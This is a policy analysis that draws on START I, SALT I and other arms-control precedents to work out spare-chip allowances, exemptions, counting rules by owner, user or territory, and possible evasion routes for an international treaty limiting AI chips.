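START I's distance rule was useful because it meant spares had to be moved in the open. Keeping spare chips in a separate building with a monitored gate would achieve the same thing, and a distance of 2 km would work nearly as well as 100 km. A storeroom inside the data centre would not be enough, since a technician could wheel a rack down the corridor. No published proposal contains a separate-building rule, but it follows from the numbers above.

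### How many spares a data centre needs

Operators can't keep every spare in a distant warehouse, because chips fail daily. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from faults in the chips' memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. That is 220 failures in about 885,000 chip-days, or roughly 9 percent of the chips per year.

This rate is probably too high for a spare allowance. Some of the chips would have worked again after a restart or repair, and new hardware under constant load tends to fail more often than hardware that has been in use for a while. But it is a published figure that negotiators could start from.

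A site needs enough spares to last until the next delivery. With 14 days' notice and up to 30 days in transit, that could take 44 days. Failures vary by chance, so the allowance also needs a margin, for which three standard deviations is a common choice:

Spares = expected failures in 44 days + 3 × √(expected failures in 44 days)

| Chips at the site | Expected failures in 44 days | Spares allowed | Share of the site |
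|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 21 | 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 109 | 141 | 1.4% |
| 100,000 | 1,094 | 1,193 | 1.2% |

START I's two to four spares for 150 silos come to between 1.3 and 2.7 percent, which is surprisingly close to the formula's result. The match is mostly luck, since missiles and chips fail for different reasons and the negotiators presumably didn't use this formula. But it suggests that an allowance of 1 or 2 percent is enough to keep equipment running and too small to be a serious reserve. For chips, the number of spares should grow with the size of the site, because a fixed four would be useless to a large data centre and a fixed thousand would let a small one double in size.

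The formula assumes that chips fail independently. A bad batch from the factory could break that assumption, so operators would want a way to request more spares. If a shorter transit limit cut total delivery time to 21 days, the largest site in the table would need only about 590 spares.

### Failure claims that hide a reserve

An owner who exaggerates how often its chips fail gains in two ways, the smaller of which is a larger allowance of spares. For a country with a million H100s, claiming a failure rate of 18 percent a year instead of 9 would justify about 11,000 extra spares, enough to fill the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably detect.

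The larger gain comes from the chips the country removes. Suppose it removes 180,000 chips a year as faulty when only 90,000 are, and receives replacements for all of them. After two years it has 180,000 working chips in its repair shops, about 15 times the spare allowance it would get by reporting honestly. These chips would go uncounted if the treaty excluded chips in repair. The draft by Scher and colleagues closes this gap by counting broken chips until their destruction is certified. False claims would then gain the country nothing under a cap on all chips, but they would still help it under a treaty that limited only installed chips and spares.

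Inspectors can test the rejected chips, but some honestly rejected chips will also pass, because some faults appear only after hours of heavy use. Suppose 20 percent of them pass. In the example, half the pile is fake and all of the fakes pass, so 60 percent of the pile passes. A hundred random tests would easily distinguish 60 percent from 20. A smaller lie is harder to catch. If the owner gains 10,000 chips a year by claiming an annual failure rate of 10 percent instead of 9, then 28 percent of the pile passes, and inspectors would need several hundred tests to be confident that the difference wasn't chance.

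A simpler safeguard would be for the maker to release a new spare only in exchange for a faulty chip, which it would test under inspection. This would keep working chips from piling up at the owner's site. The owner could still break chips on purpose and send them in, but this would be expensive and gain it nothing. The exchange would have to include makers in other countries, and it would fail if the maker and the government were cheating together.

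Failure rates could also affect how many chips the world makes. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets its Executive Council cap annual production at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth. For a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, a failure rate of 9 percent would justify 1.8 million replacements a year. If the Council accepted a rate of 18 percent, factories could legally make another 1.8 million a year.

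## Exempted categories and the limits placed on them

START I left some weapons out of its central limits. Both countries had to test missiles, train crews, launch satellites and supply museums, and neither wanted these activities to use up its allowance of 1,600 missiles and bombers. But either country could easily have used an unlimited exemption to keep extra weapons. Article IV, in the text published by the U.S. Department of State, therefore restricts nearly every exempt category.

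| Exempt items | Cap | Permitted places | Required difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles at test ranges | 35, falling to 25 after seven years | Test ranges | None |
| Test launchers | 45, falling to 40 after seven years | Test ranges | None |
| Training launchers | 60 | Silo versions only at silo bases and training sites | Mobile versions must look different to satellites |
| Non-nuclear, training and former heavy bombers | 75 in total | Training bombers only at training sites | Distinguishable from other bombers of their type |
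| Test bombers | 20 | Flight-test centres and bomber factories | None |
| Launchers at space-launch sites | 20 | No more than five sites | None |
| Items put on display after signature | 20 each of launchers, missiles, canisters and bombers | Not set in the articles | Not set in the articles |

Excluding museum pieces, at most 215 launchers and bombers could be exempt, or 13 percent of the 1,600. Sixty of those were training launchers, which could hold only dummy missiles.

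For most exempted categories, the treaty names a purpose for the items, limits their number, confines them to certain places and, where location is not enough, requires a difference that the other side can see. Test launchers needed no markings because they had to stay at test ranges, except for a few rail-mobile ones that could leave for up to 30 days at a time. Mobile training launchers could be mistaken for real ones, so they had to be incapable of firing a missile and had to look different from both real launchers and ordinary vehicles.

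A stated purpose alone was seldom enough for an exemption. The main exception was missiles developed and tested solely to intercept objects above the Earth's surface, which START I did not limit. But if a country had flight-tested or deployed a ballistic missile to deliver weapons, every missile of that type counted as a weapon carrier.

One exemption covered a fixed group of aircraft, the Soviet navy's 37 Tu-95RTs patrol planes, which were built on the design of the Tu-95 bomber. They would have taken up nearly half of the limit of 75 non-nuclear, training and former bombers. In letters printed in the US State Department's *START Treaty Associated Documents*, the two governments agreed to exclude these 37 from the limit. The aircraft had no bomb bays and carried extra radar housings. They could not share bases with heavy bombers, and the United States could ask to see every one of them.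 Any that the Soviet Union built later would count as former bombers.

### Cruise missiles at sea

START I did not cover long-range nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines. In separate political declarations, each side promised to announce every year how many it planned to deploy, and never to deploy more than 880. Although that was about 15 percent of the treaty's 6,000-warhead limit, the declarations did not provide for inspections, designate permitted locations or require markings.

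The pattern would have been hard to apply to nuclear Tomahawks, which looked much like conventional ones and fitted the same launch tubes. Inspectors would have had to examine missiles aboard warships, which the US Navy strongly opposed. The promise was never seriously tested, because President Bush announced in September 1991, two months after the treaty was signed, that the United States would remove its nuclear Tomahawks from its ships.

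Small stocks of AI chips are more like these cruise missiles than like test launchers, because they can be almost anywhere and an exempt chip often looks the same as a counted one.

### Gaming cards

Graphics cards for video games do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips, but US export rules have treated them more leniently. Under the October 2023 rule, a chip not designed or marketed for data centres was exempt from control if its TPP was below 4,800. Above that level, exporters could send it to China if they first notified the Commerce Department and the department did not object. The department has revised its chip rules several times since, so this treatment may have changed.

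NVIDIA's RTX 5090, a leading gaming card released in January 2025, has a peak rate of 419 trillion 8-bit multiply-accumulates per second:

TPP = 2 × 419 × 8 = 6,704

15,824 ÷ 6,704 = 2.36 cards per H100

The figure overstates the card's performance in training. Training usually multiplies 16-bit numbers and adds up the results in 32 bits to preserve accuracy, and NVIDIA's gaming cards run at half speed in that mode. By that measure, 4.7 cards match one H100. The cards also lack the fast links that join data-centre chips. Even so, a million of them would have the same combined TPP as 424,000 H100s.

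The 2023 rule uses a purpose and a performance ceiling, but whether a chip is "marketed for data centres" depends on how it is sold rather than on the chip itself. The RTX 5090 uses the same die design as the RTX PRO 6000, which NVIDIA sells in a server version with three times the 5090's memory. Workshops in China have also converted RTX 4090 gaming cards for server use by moving the chips onto new boards and doubling their memory.

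A rule based on location would work better. In 2017, NVIDIA added a clause to its driver licence that barred gaming cards from data centres, except for blockchain work. A treaty could similarly exempt a gaming card in a personal computer but count it once somebody mounts it in a server, though no published proposal contains the rule in this form. Inspectors could apply it wherever they had access, but they would rarely have access to a private workshop.

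### Sixteen H100s, by speed or by memory

Scher and colleagues exempt small holdings of chips, regardless of what the chips are used for. Their definition of an AI chip can include hardware that was not designed for AI but works well for it, so gaming cards get no special exemption. The agreement covers a group of chips if their combined TPP exceeds 253,184 or their combined accelerator memory exceeds 1,280 GB, which are the totals for 16 H100s.

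The memory test catches chips that TPP undercounts:

| Chip | Most allowed by speed | Most allowed by memory | Largest exempt holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 50 | 16 | 16 |
| H100 (80 GB) | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 (141 GB) | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| H20 (96 GB) | 106 | 13 | 13 |
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 37 | 40 | 37 |

On speed alone, a laboratory could keep 106 H20s without telling anyone. The memory test cuts that to 13.

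Chips count as one group if they share a site, a job or links faster than 25 gigabits per second. Scher and colleagues chose that speed because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so a few chips in people's homes would not accidentally count as a cluster. A university department could keep two eight-chip H100 servers in one building without declaring them, because they would be exactly at the limit, but a third server would exceed it.

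The number 16 is a compromise. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed would need about a week to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring of training begins, and two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists own them. A lower threshold would also require finding smaller clusters, which gets very difficult below about 100 chips. Scher and colleagues accept that 8 might be the right number.

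Gaming cards weaken the argument from price. At the RTX 5090's list price of $2,000, the largest exempt holding of 37 cards costs $74,000, although shops have often charged much more. Few people own that many, but a small company easily could.

Other proposals set higher thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten list one by Andrea Miotti and colleagues that would regulate clusters from 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 100 H100s, and one by Anthony Aguirre that would start at 10¹⁸, or about 1,000 H100s. Satellites cannot reliably find clusters of either size.

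The draft by Scher and colleagues caps the size of each holding but not the number of holdings. START I instead capped each country's total number of training launchers and test bombers. The difference matters most if someone can use many small holdings together.

### A hundred holdings of 15

Suppose a government or a company sets up separate holdings of 15 H100s each, all below the threshold, and uses them to train one model. The table shows how many days the chips would need to reach 10²⁴ operations if they ran at half their rated 16-bit speed. The last two columns show the time needed if training across separate sites takes 30 percent more computing, or five times as much.

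| Holdings | H100s | No loss | 30% more computing | Five times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1,560 | 2,030 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 150 | 156 | 203 | 780 |
| 100 | 1,500 | 16 | 20 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 7.8 |

The chips for a hundred holdings would cost about $47 million at 2025 prices. Even with the heavy loss shown in the last column, they would finish a prohibited run in eleven weeks.

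Each site could keep a full copy of the model, train it on different data for several hours, and then exchange its changes with the other sites. A model with 75 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes up 150 GB at two bytes per parameter, which a 1 gigabit per second connection can send in 20 minutes. If the sites exchanged changes every twelve hours, sending and receiving would take about 6 percent of the time, on links 25 times slower than the speed in the draft's networking test. This would still break the rule against sites working on a job together, but inspectors would first have to discover the joint work.

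It is less certain that such training works well at this scale. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be feasible at a price a state would accept, and give the example of a run split among 20 data centres that costs 30 percent more. They base this on their reading of the research rather than on a test. They also cite Google's training of Gemini Ultra across several data centres, but Google used its own very fast network. Training would become less efficient the longer the sites worked apart, and a hundred sites would be harder to coordinate than twenty.

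Memory is the better obstacle, which is why the draft limits it as well as speed. In a common set-up, training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the model and its working data. Fifteen H100s have 1,200 GB, enough for at most 75 billion parameters. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion and would need about 10,700 GB, so nine holdings connected by fast links would have to share each copy. An owner can partly get around the memory limit by moving some of the working data into a server's ordinary memory, which the draft does not count.

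In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests that a memory limit might be enough to address distributed training. If not, he would consider lowering the threshold, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. He concedes that skilled adversaries might evade the internet providers.

A national cap on exempt chips, modelled on START I, would suit a limit on total capacity better than a ban on large training runs. A country with 5 million H100-equivalents might limit its exempt holdings to 1 percent, or 50,000. Exempting that many would do little harm to a limit on total capacity, just as 20 test bombers hardly affected a balance of 1,600 missiles and bombers. But the percentage is irrelevant to a ban on large training runs, because the hundred holdings in the example contain only 1,500 chips, or 0.03 percent of that country's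 stock, which is well under the cap.

### Chips sold for running models

Some companies sell chips specifically for inference, which means running a finished model. If inference is harmless and training is dangerous, exempting these chips would spare a lot of useful business from the rules. But owners might still be able to use the chips for training.

An owner could often train models on chips sold for inference. Amazon sold Inferentia2 for running models and the first Trainium for training them, but both chips have two processing cores of the same design, 32 GB of memory and the same peak speed. They differ mainly in the links between chips. Huawei has presented one version of its Ascend 950 as suited both to training and to the part of inference that generates text word by word, since both need fast memory.

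The first chip from the American company Groq differs physically from an H100. It has 0.23 GB of memory, all on the die, and none of the memory stacks that surround an H100. Running a model with 75 billion parameters at one byte each would take about 330 of these chips, while training it in the usual way would take more than 5,000. A treaty could reasonably treat such a chip as START I treated a mobile training launcher, as a device whose construction rules out the dangerous use. The exemption would have to depend on the chip's memory and links, because its name is not evidence of what it can do.

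Reinforcement learning makes even this exemption doubtful. In this form of training, the model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model toward the better ones. Producing the attempts is inference, which takes about 2 operations per parameter for each word or part of a word. Learning from them takes about 6. If the developer keeps one attempt in four, inference takes 8 operations for every 6 used in learning, or 57 percent of the arithmetic. Its share of the time is even larger because chips produce text inefficiently. OpenRLHF is an open-source program for this kind of training, and its developers put that share at about 80 percent.

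The work also divides easily between sites. The chips that produce the text need only a copy of the latest model, and the text they send back is far smaller. According to Barnett, the weights (the stored parameters) of the largest open models total about 1 TB, which a 25-gigabit link can deliver in under six minutes. In 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way, with contributors around the world producing the text on their own machines. The division of labour worked, although the gains were modest and the run started from an existing model.

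Scher and colleagues limit further training of models that predate the agreement to 10²³ operations, and their definition of training includes reinforcement learning. If a treaty exempted inference chips and left their operations out of that total, a developer in the example could use the whole 10²³ for learning and another 1.3 × 10²³, uncounted, for producing text. Slow links would not prevent this. A treaty could exempt true inference chips from a cap on hardware, but it should still count the operations they use to produce text for training.

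### Whether to exempt small owners at all

The practical case for exempting small holdings is strong. The world probably has more than 10,000 data centres with enough power for 100 H100s, and the number of smaller sites must be far higher. Inspecting them all would be expensive, and inspectors would find mostly university servers and gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and they also consider it morally undesirable. A treaty that sent inspectors into people's homes would also quickly lose public support, including among people who favour controls on large data centres.

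The case against this exemption gets stronger over time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year, and Barnett cites estimates of up to a factor of 60. At the lower rate, a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to about 5 after one year and 0.6 after three to give the same protection. After three years, two RTX 5090s would exceed the limit. START I's exemptions did not weaken this way, because a test launcher could still fire only one missile at a time a decade after the treaty was signed in 1991.

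The draft tries to prevent this erosion by restricting research. It also lets the head of its technical body lower the cluster threshold immediately for 30 days if delay would be dangerous, after which the Executive Council must approve the change. But a threshold low enough to cover ordinary gaming computers would bring back the cost and privacy problems that the exemption was meant to avoid.

It would help to register small owners' chips even if the owners are exempt from inspection. Under the draft, governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales to small owners, although its commentary mentions registering every sale above one H100-equivalent as a stricter option. Registering new data-centre chips would take little extra work, because the coalition would already be tracking them from the factory. A hundred purchases of 15 H100s through related companies would then at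 least leave a pattern in the records. Registration would help much less with gaming cards, because shops have already sold millions without recording the buyers.

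## Whose account an item held abroad belongs to

A national ceiling requires a rule for which country's total each item counts toward. For strategic missiles this was usually easy, because the state that operated a missile also owned it and kept it at home. A chip, however, can be located in Malaysia, owned by an American company, housed in a building run by a Singaporean company and used by a developer in Beijing.

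### The ban on basing abroad

START I (the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) barred both sides from basing the weapons it limited outside their national territory. An annex, the *Agreed Statements*, confined the weapons to permanent bases specified in the treaty. Counting by location and counting by operator therefore gave the same total, and inspectors could work without a third country's permission.

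Applying the ban required a definition of national territory. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* counts Guam, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Virgin Islands as part of US national territory. Guam had no permanently based bombers in 1991, but the two sides agreed that any based there later would come under the full rules, including inspection.

Holy Loch in Scotland was a harder case because American missile submarines had used it since 1961. The correspondence about it appears alongside the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Early Exhibitions of Strategic Offensive Arms*. In July 1991, Secretary of State James Baker told the Soviet foreign minister that the United States did not consider its operations there to be basing. But he promised to withdraw the submarines within five months of START I's entry into force and not to make a similar arrangement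 again. He would not accept a right to inspect sites outside national territory. The two sides instead agreed to discuss any concerns, and did not rule out visits.

Submarines could still call at foreign ports, and bombers could operate from abroad temporarily, for example in a conventional war. If bombers were going to stay abroad for more than 30 days, their owner had to tell the other side before the 30 days were up. If more than 30 bombers were abroad at once, it had to do so within 48 hours.

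*Measures for the Further Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (New START) kept the ban and required notice of bombers temporarily abroad. The notification rules published by the United States Government list only ten broad regions, such as Northern Europe and East Asia, for reporting where the bombers were. That was enough for counting because a bomber stayed in its owner's total wherever it went.

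### British and French submarines

During the SALT I negotiations, the Soviet Union argued that allied submarines should affect the American total. In a statement of 17 May 1972, printed with the *Interim Agreement (SALT I)*, it said that the United States and its NATO allies together could have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 launchers. The American share was 41 submarines with 656 launchers, which left nine submarines with 144 launchers for the allies, presumably four British and five French submarines with 16 launchers each. The Soviet Union claimed the right to a matching increase if the allies built more submarines than they had in service or under construction at signature.

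The Soviet claim would have kept the United States from using its full SALT I allowance. The agreement allowed it up to 710 launchers, which with the allies' 144 makes 854. That is 54 more than the Soviet figure of 800, and 54 is exactly the number of launchers the United States could have added by scrapping old ones. The American delegation rejected the Soviet reasoning on 24 May and again on 26 May, the day of signature. Both governments could still sign because the agreement gave the Soviet Union a higher ceiling without explanation, so Moscow could call the difference partial compensation for allied submarines even though Washington rejected that reading.

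By 1991 the United States had agreed to sell Trident II missiles to Britain, but START I barred transfers of strategic arms to third countries. The negotiators exempted existing cooperation, and both sides acknowledged that the American arrangement with Britain was the only case involving such transfers. None of the 64 tubes on Britain's four Trident submarines counted toward START I's ceiling of 1,600, though they equal 4 percent of it.

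Britain's spare missiles were to be stored at King's Bay in Georgia. In July 1990, the chief American negotiator clarified that the United States would treat any missile launched from American soil as its own, while launches from British submarines were a matter for Britain alone. This mattered because START I counted warheads by missile type. Britain could test a Trident II with any number of warheads without changing the number attributed to American Trident IIs. The Soviet Union accepted the exemption but said that it could withdraw from START I if British-American cooperation changed in a way that circumvented the treaty and altered the strategic balance.

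### Soviet missiles in three new countries

The Soviet Union broke up five months after START I was signed, leaving about 360 of its ICBMs in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Ukraine's parliament claimed ownership of the nuclear weapons on its territory in 1993, but Moscow still controlled their launch. One country therefore held and claimed the weapons while another operated them, a situation that START I's ban on foreign basing had been meant to prevent.

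The five governments dealt with this in the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992. Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus jointly took over the Soviet obligations under START I and agreed to divide the limits among themselves. Under START I, "national territory" now meant the combined territory of all four, so a missile in Ukraine did not count as being abroad. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as non-nuclear states, and the last warheads left for Russia in November 1996. All five governments had representatives on START I's joint commission, the JCIC of the U.S. State Department's *JCIC Joint Statements ("S" Series)*.

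A joint account let the five governments apply the limits before they had settled who owned the missiles. A chip treaty could use one for the European Union, where companies move equipment freely between member states. It would suit countries that don't trust each other less well, since each would want to know how much of the allowance was its own. The Lisbon arrangement was easier to accept because three of the four successor states had agreed to give up the weapons.

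### Four ways to assign a chip

A chip treaty could assign each chip to the country where it is located, or to the home country of its owner, the site's operator or the user who rents it. In the following invented case, each test gives a different answer. An American cloud company owns 50,000 H100s in Johor, Malaysia, in a data centre run by a Singaporean company. A Chinese AI developer rents 30,000 of them over the internet, and the other 20,000 are unrented. Only the United States and China have joined the treaty.

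| Test | Country the chips belong to | Added to the US total | Added to China's total | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Malaysia | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Owner | United States | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Operator | Singapore | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |
| User | China, for the rented chips | 0 | 30,000 | 20,000 |

The two governments could also use different tests. If Washington counted only chips in the United States and Beijing counted only chips that Chinese companies owned, both would report zero. If Washington counted by owner and Beijing by user, they would report a total of 80,000 chips when there are only 50,000.

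Territory is the easiest test to check, because satellites and inspectors look at places. But it would let a company stay under its country's ceiling by building abroad. START I closed that route by banning countries from basing the weapons it covered abroad. A similar ban on AI chips would be very disruptive for an industry that already has data centres worldwide. Host countries would also object, since many want local data centres for speed, jobs or control over their own data.

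Ownership is fairly easy to trace through purchase records, at least for large companies, though an estimated million chips have no traceable owner. Companies can also rearrange ownership easily. They increasingly finance chips through separate legal entities that buy the hardware and lease it back, so a treaty would have to trace ownership past these entities to the ultimate parent company. Even then, a chip bought by a Gulf investment fund and leased to an American developer for five years would count as the Gulf state's.

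"Operator" has two meanings for a data centre. The Singaporean company runs the building and can cut the power, while the American company runs the servers and decides who may log in. The American company's role is closer to that of the armed forces that could launch a missile. If the treaty defined the operator as whoever controls access to the servers, all 50,000 chips would count toward the American total under the operator test, as they do under the owner test.

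The user test comes closest to measuring who benefits, but users change quickly. At half their rated speed, 30,000 H100s would take about 19 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. A developer that rented them for one day would average only 82 chips over the year. The treaty would have to count each user's peak number of chips instead of the average, or count operations.

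The choice between the owner test and the user test depends on what the cap is for. The user test counts too many chips against China if the cap is meant to limit what China could do in a crisis, because the American company could lock the Chinese developer out within minutes. But if the cap is meant to limit how much AI training Chinese companies do in ordinary times, the owner test misses all 30,000 rented chips.

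### National allocations in the AI Diffusion Rule

The US Commerce Department came close to running such accounts in 2025. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in January of that year. It divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, faced few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes were largely shut out. Most other countries, including Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, received a national allocation for 2025 to 2027:

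790,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,824 = about 49,900 H100-equivalents

Small orders, of up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per buyer per year, did not use up the allocation. Neither did chips for companies that the department had approved in advance. Approved companies from the United States and its close partners had ceilings of their own instead:

| Location | Limit on the company's total AI computing power |
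|---|---|
| Outside the United States and the 18 partners | No more than 25% |
| In any one country outside that group | No more than 7% |
| In the United States, for American companies | At least 50% |

An American company that owned 2 million H100-equivalents would have to keep at least 1 million at home and could put up to 500,000 outside the partner group, with no more than 140,000 in any one country. That company alone could therefore install almost three times Malaysia's national allocation in Malaysia. The allocation mainly covered chips going to buyers without special approval, so it did not limit the total number of chips in the country. The ceilings on approved companies depended first on who owned the chips and then on where they were located.

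The AI Diffusion Rule also considered where a subsidiary's parent company was based, so a data centre in Germany with a Chinese parent was not treated as German. But neither the national allocations nor the company ceilings assigned chips to the customers who rented them, so the 30,000 chips in Johor would not have counted against China.

The percentage ceilings would have kept most American computing power close to home, as intended. But they did not cap the total, because a company that installed more chips at home could also install more abroad. An arms control treaty would need a fixed limit as well.

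The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. It called the rule burdensome and said it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nobody therefore knows whether the accounts would have worked. The complaint about status would also apply to any treaty that gave countries unequal allocations.

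Washington then turned to individual deals. In May 2025, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of NVIDIA's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies building there. The Emirates would gain 500,000 chips a year if chips are counted by territory, but only 100,000 if they are counted by owner.

### Renting instead of buying

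American export controls cover goods, software and technology that cross a border or reach a foreign buyer. When a customer in China rents a chip that stays in Malaysia, the chip does neither, and the Commerce Department has generally not treated such rentals as exports. Chinese companies could therefore lawfully rent chips they were not allowed to buy.

The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 60 hard drives of training data in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, which would be 2,400 chips if each server held eight. It had first arranged the rental through a subsidiary in Singapore and later switched to a company registered in Malaysia with Malaysian directors. A user test based only on the name on the contract would have assigned the chips to Malaysia.

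US policy has since put more weight on who uses a chip. In May 2025, the department warned that a supplier may need a licence if it knows that its chips will train AI models for Chinese companies to support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the department control remote access as it controls exports. The department's rule changes of November 2026 also covered rentals abroad. These measures restrict who may use a chip, but they do not count the computing each country rents.

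A treaty could require notice of large rentals, as the arms treaties did for bombers abroad. A 30-day threshold would be useless when 19 hours can be enough, so the threshold would have to combine the number of chips with the time. At half speed, an H100 needs 234 days to perform 10²² operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues would start monitoring training. Any other combination totaling 234 chip-days, such as 234 chips for a day, would also reach that level. At around $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $11,000, so cloud companies would be sending notices about many ordinary customers. A threshold ten times higher would be more practical, but a developer could then stay below it by splitting its work among several cloud companies. Catching that would require the companies to report customers' identities to a common register, which they would resist.

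### Who should report the chips

Counting a chip for one country does not settle who must report it. In the Johor example, Malaysia can best report how many chips are in the building. It can ask for electricity records and admit inspectors, but it may know little about the owner's customers. The American government can demand records from an American company under its own laws, but it can't send inspectors to Johor without Malaysia's consent.

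The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a more useful model here than START I, which gave neither side a right to inspect in third countries. American missiles covered by the 1987 treaty were based in several West European countries, whose governments signed a separate agreement with the United States allowing Soviet inspections at the bases. The missiles still counted as American. Under a chip treaty, chips held abroad could likewise stay in the owner's account, and the parties could ask each host country for a standing agreement on inspections.

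If only the host state reported, a chip that arrived in Malaysia without the government's knowledge would appear in no declaration. If only the owner's state reported, the American company could report 46,000 chips in Johor when it had 50,000, and nobody would have a second figure to check that against. Dual reporting would catch both errors, unless the company and the host were cheating together. Each government would submit serial numbers, and the treaty body would match the two lists and count a chip on both lists once. The International Atomic Energy Agency already matches reports of nuclear material from the sending and receiving states in this way.

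Dual reporting doubles the paperwork and produces false alarms. If 1 percent of the records for 5 million chips abroad disagreed because of typing errors or late updates, inspectors would have 50,000 discrepancies to resolve. A few emails would probably settle most of them, but a small inspectorate would need a rule for which ones to pursue, such as pursuing those where many chips are missing from one site.

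The most workable rule seems to be to count a chip for its owner's country, have the host confirm it, and keep a separate account of rentals. If the owner's country is outside the treaty, the chip would count for the user's country instead. For example, if the Johor chips belonged to an Emirati company and the Emirates had not joined, the 30,000 rented chips would count for China, and the other 20,000 would count for no country until a Chinese or American customer rented them. This combined rule is based on the tests above and does not appear in any published proposal. It would limit double counting but still depend on cloud companies outside the treaty revealing their customers.

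### Countries outside the agreement

A country outside the treaty would be a problem even if it never rented to a member, because owners who wanted to avoid the limits could build data centres there. Following the example of START I's ban on transfers, the treaty could forbid members from selling chips to any country that has not accepted inspections. As long as American designers, Taiwanese plants and a few memory makers supply most of the world's advanced chips, few countries could build large data centres without buying from them. China would have to apply the same ban to Huawei's chips, or countries outside the treaty would buy those instead.

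An exemption for existing arrangements, like the one for Trident, would be much larger for chips. Britain's 64 tubes were a small force compared with the American one, while the AI Diffusion Rule would have let American companies keep up to half of their computing power abroad. Existing data centres would therefore need to count from the start, even if their owners did not have to move them.

China could also revive the Soviet argument of 1972 and ask for compensation for chips in Japan, South Korea or Britain. Washington could answer, as it did then, that its allies are independent. But the Chinese argument would be stronger than the Soviet one, because an American company can use a chip in Tokyo from California, whereas the US Navy could not operate a British submarine remotely. Counting chips toward the owner's country, and chips rented from outsiders toward the user's, would answer part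 of the complaint, but it would leave out chips that Japanese companies own and use themselves. Beijing might then ask for the Soviet formula, under which growth in an ally's stock above an agreed level would raise China's own ceiling. The United States would have trouble accepting a limit on China that loosened as Japan bought more chips. The two sides would also have to agree on who counts as whose ally, including countries like the Emirates, which buy American chips and do a great deal of business with China.

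### Chips leaving Taiwan

Taiwan would be a difficult case even under a rule that worked well for other countries. Most advanced AI chips are fabricated there, and many would enter the count when they left a Taiwanese packaging or test plant. Under the territory test, a large part of the world's new supply would briefly count as Taiwan's. If Taiwan shipped 10 million H100-equivalents a year (an illustrative figure) and each chip stayed two weeks after leaving the plant, its account would hold about 380,000 at any time, although most would already belong to foreign buyers.

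The political problem is worse. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, and the United States has no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan. A treaty that gave Taiwan a national account would probably be unacceptable to Beijing. One that defined China's territory to include Taiwan would be unacceptable in Taipei and Washington. If such a treaty counted chips by territory, it would also count chips on their way to American companies against China.

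The owner test avoids much of this, because the treaty could count each chip for the buyer's country as soon as it left the plant. The parties would list TSMC's factories as monitored sites without stating whose territory they stood on. The inspections have a precedent in the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which still applies nuclear safeguards in Taiwan under arrangements from before Taiwan lost its seat at the United Nations. The agency describes its relations with the authorities there as non-governmental. But Taiwanese companies also buy chips for their own use, and those chips would still need an account. Without naming the country, negotiators could give these companies a separate allowance, as the AI Diffusion Rule gave approved companies their own ceilings.

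## Counting rules that are knowingly inaccurate

Both governments knew that some totals under START I were wrong. An empty silo counted as if it held a missile, and a missile could count for more warheads than it carried. Such rules are counting fictions, which both parties know to be inaccurate but accept because they can verify the count or could not agree on a better rule.

If a treaty counts a bomber that can carry 20 weapons as one weapon, the count is a fiction, because both sides know about the other 19. If a clerk forgets to enter two bombers in the database, that is an error, and the other side can ask for a correction. If the air force hides the two bombers in a hangar, it has violated the treaty.

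Outside observers can't always tell an error from a deliberate violation. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a finding that Russia may have exceeded New START's warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Inspections had stopped years earlier, so the United States could not establish whether Russia had exceeded the limit, let alone whether it had meant to.

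### Ten, eight or one warhead per bomber

The largest fictions in the strategic arms treaties concerned heavy bombers. START I, in the text published by the U.S. Department of State, counted them as follows:

| Bomber | Warheads counted for each | Most long-range nuclear cruise missiles allowed on each |
|---|---|---|
| First 150 American cruise-missile bombers | 10 | 20 |
| First 180 Soviet cruise-missile bombers | 8 | 16 |
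| Any further cruise-missile bombers | The number the aircraft is equipped for | 20 American, 16 Soviet |
| Other nuclear bombers | 1 | 0 |

The two sides' figures differ, but they let each side leave about 1,500 cruise missiles out of its total. The 150 American bombers could carry 3,000 cruise missiles but counted as 1,500 warheads, and the 180 Soviet bombers could carry 2,880 but counted as 1,440.

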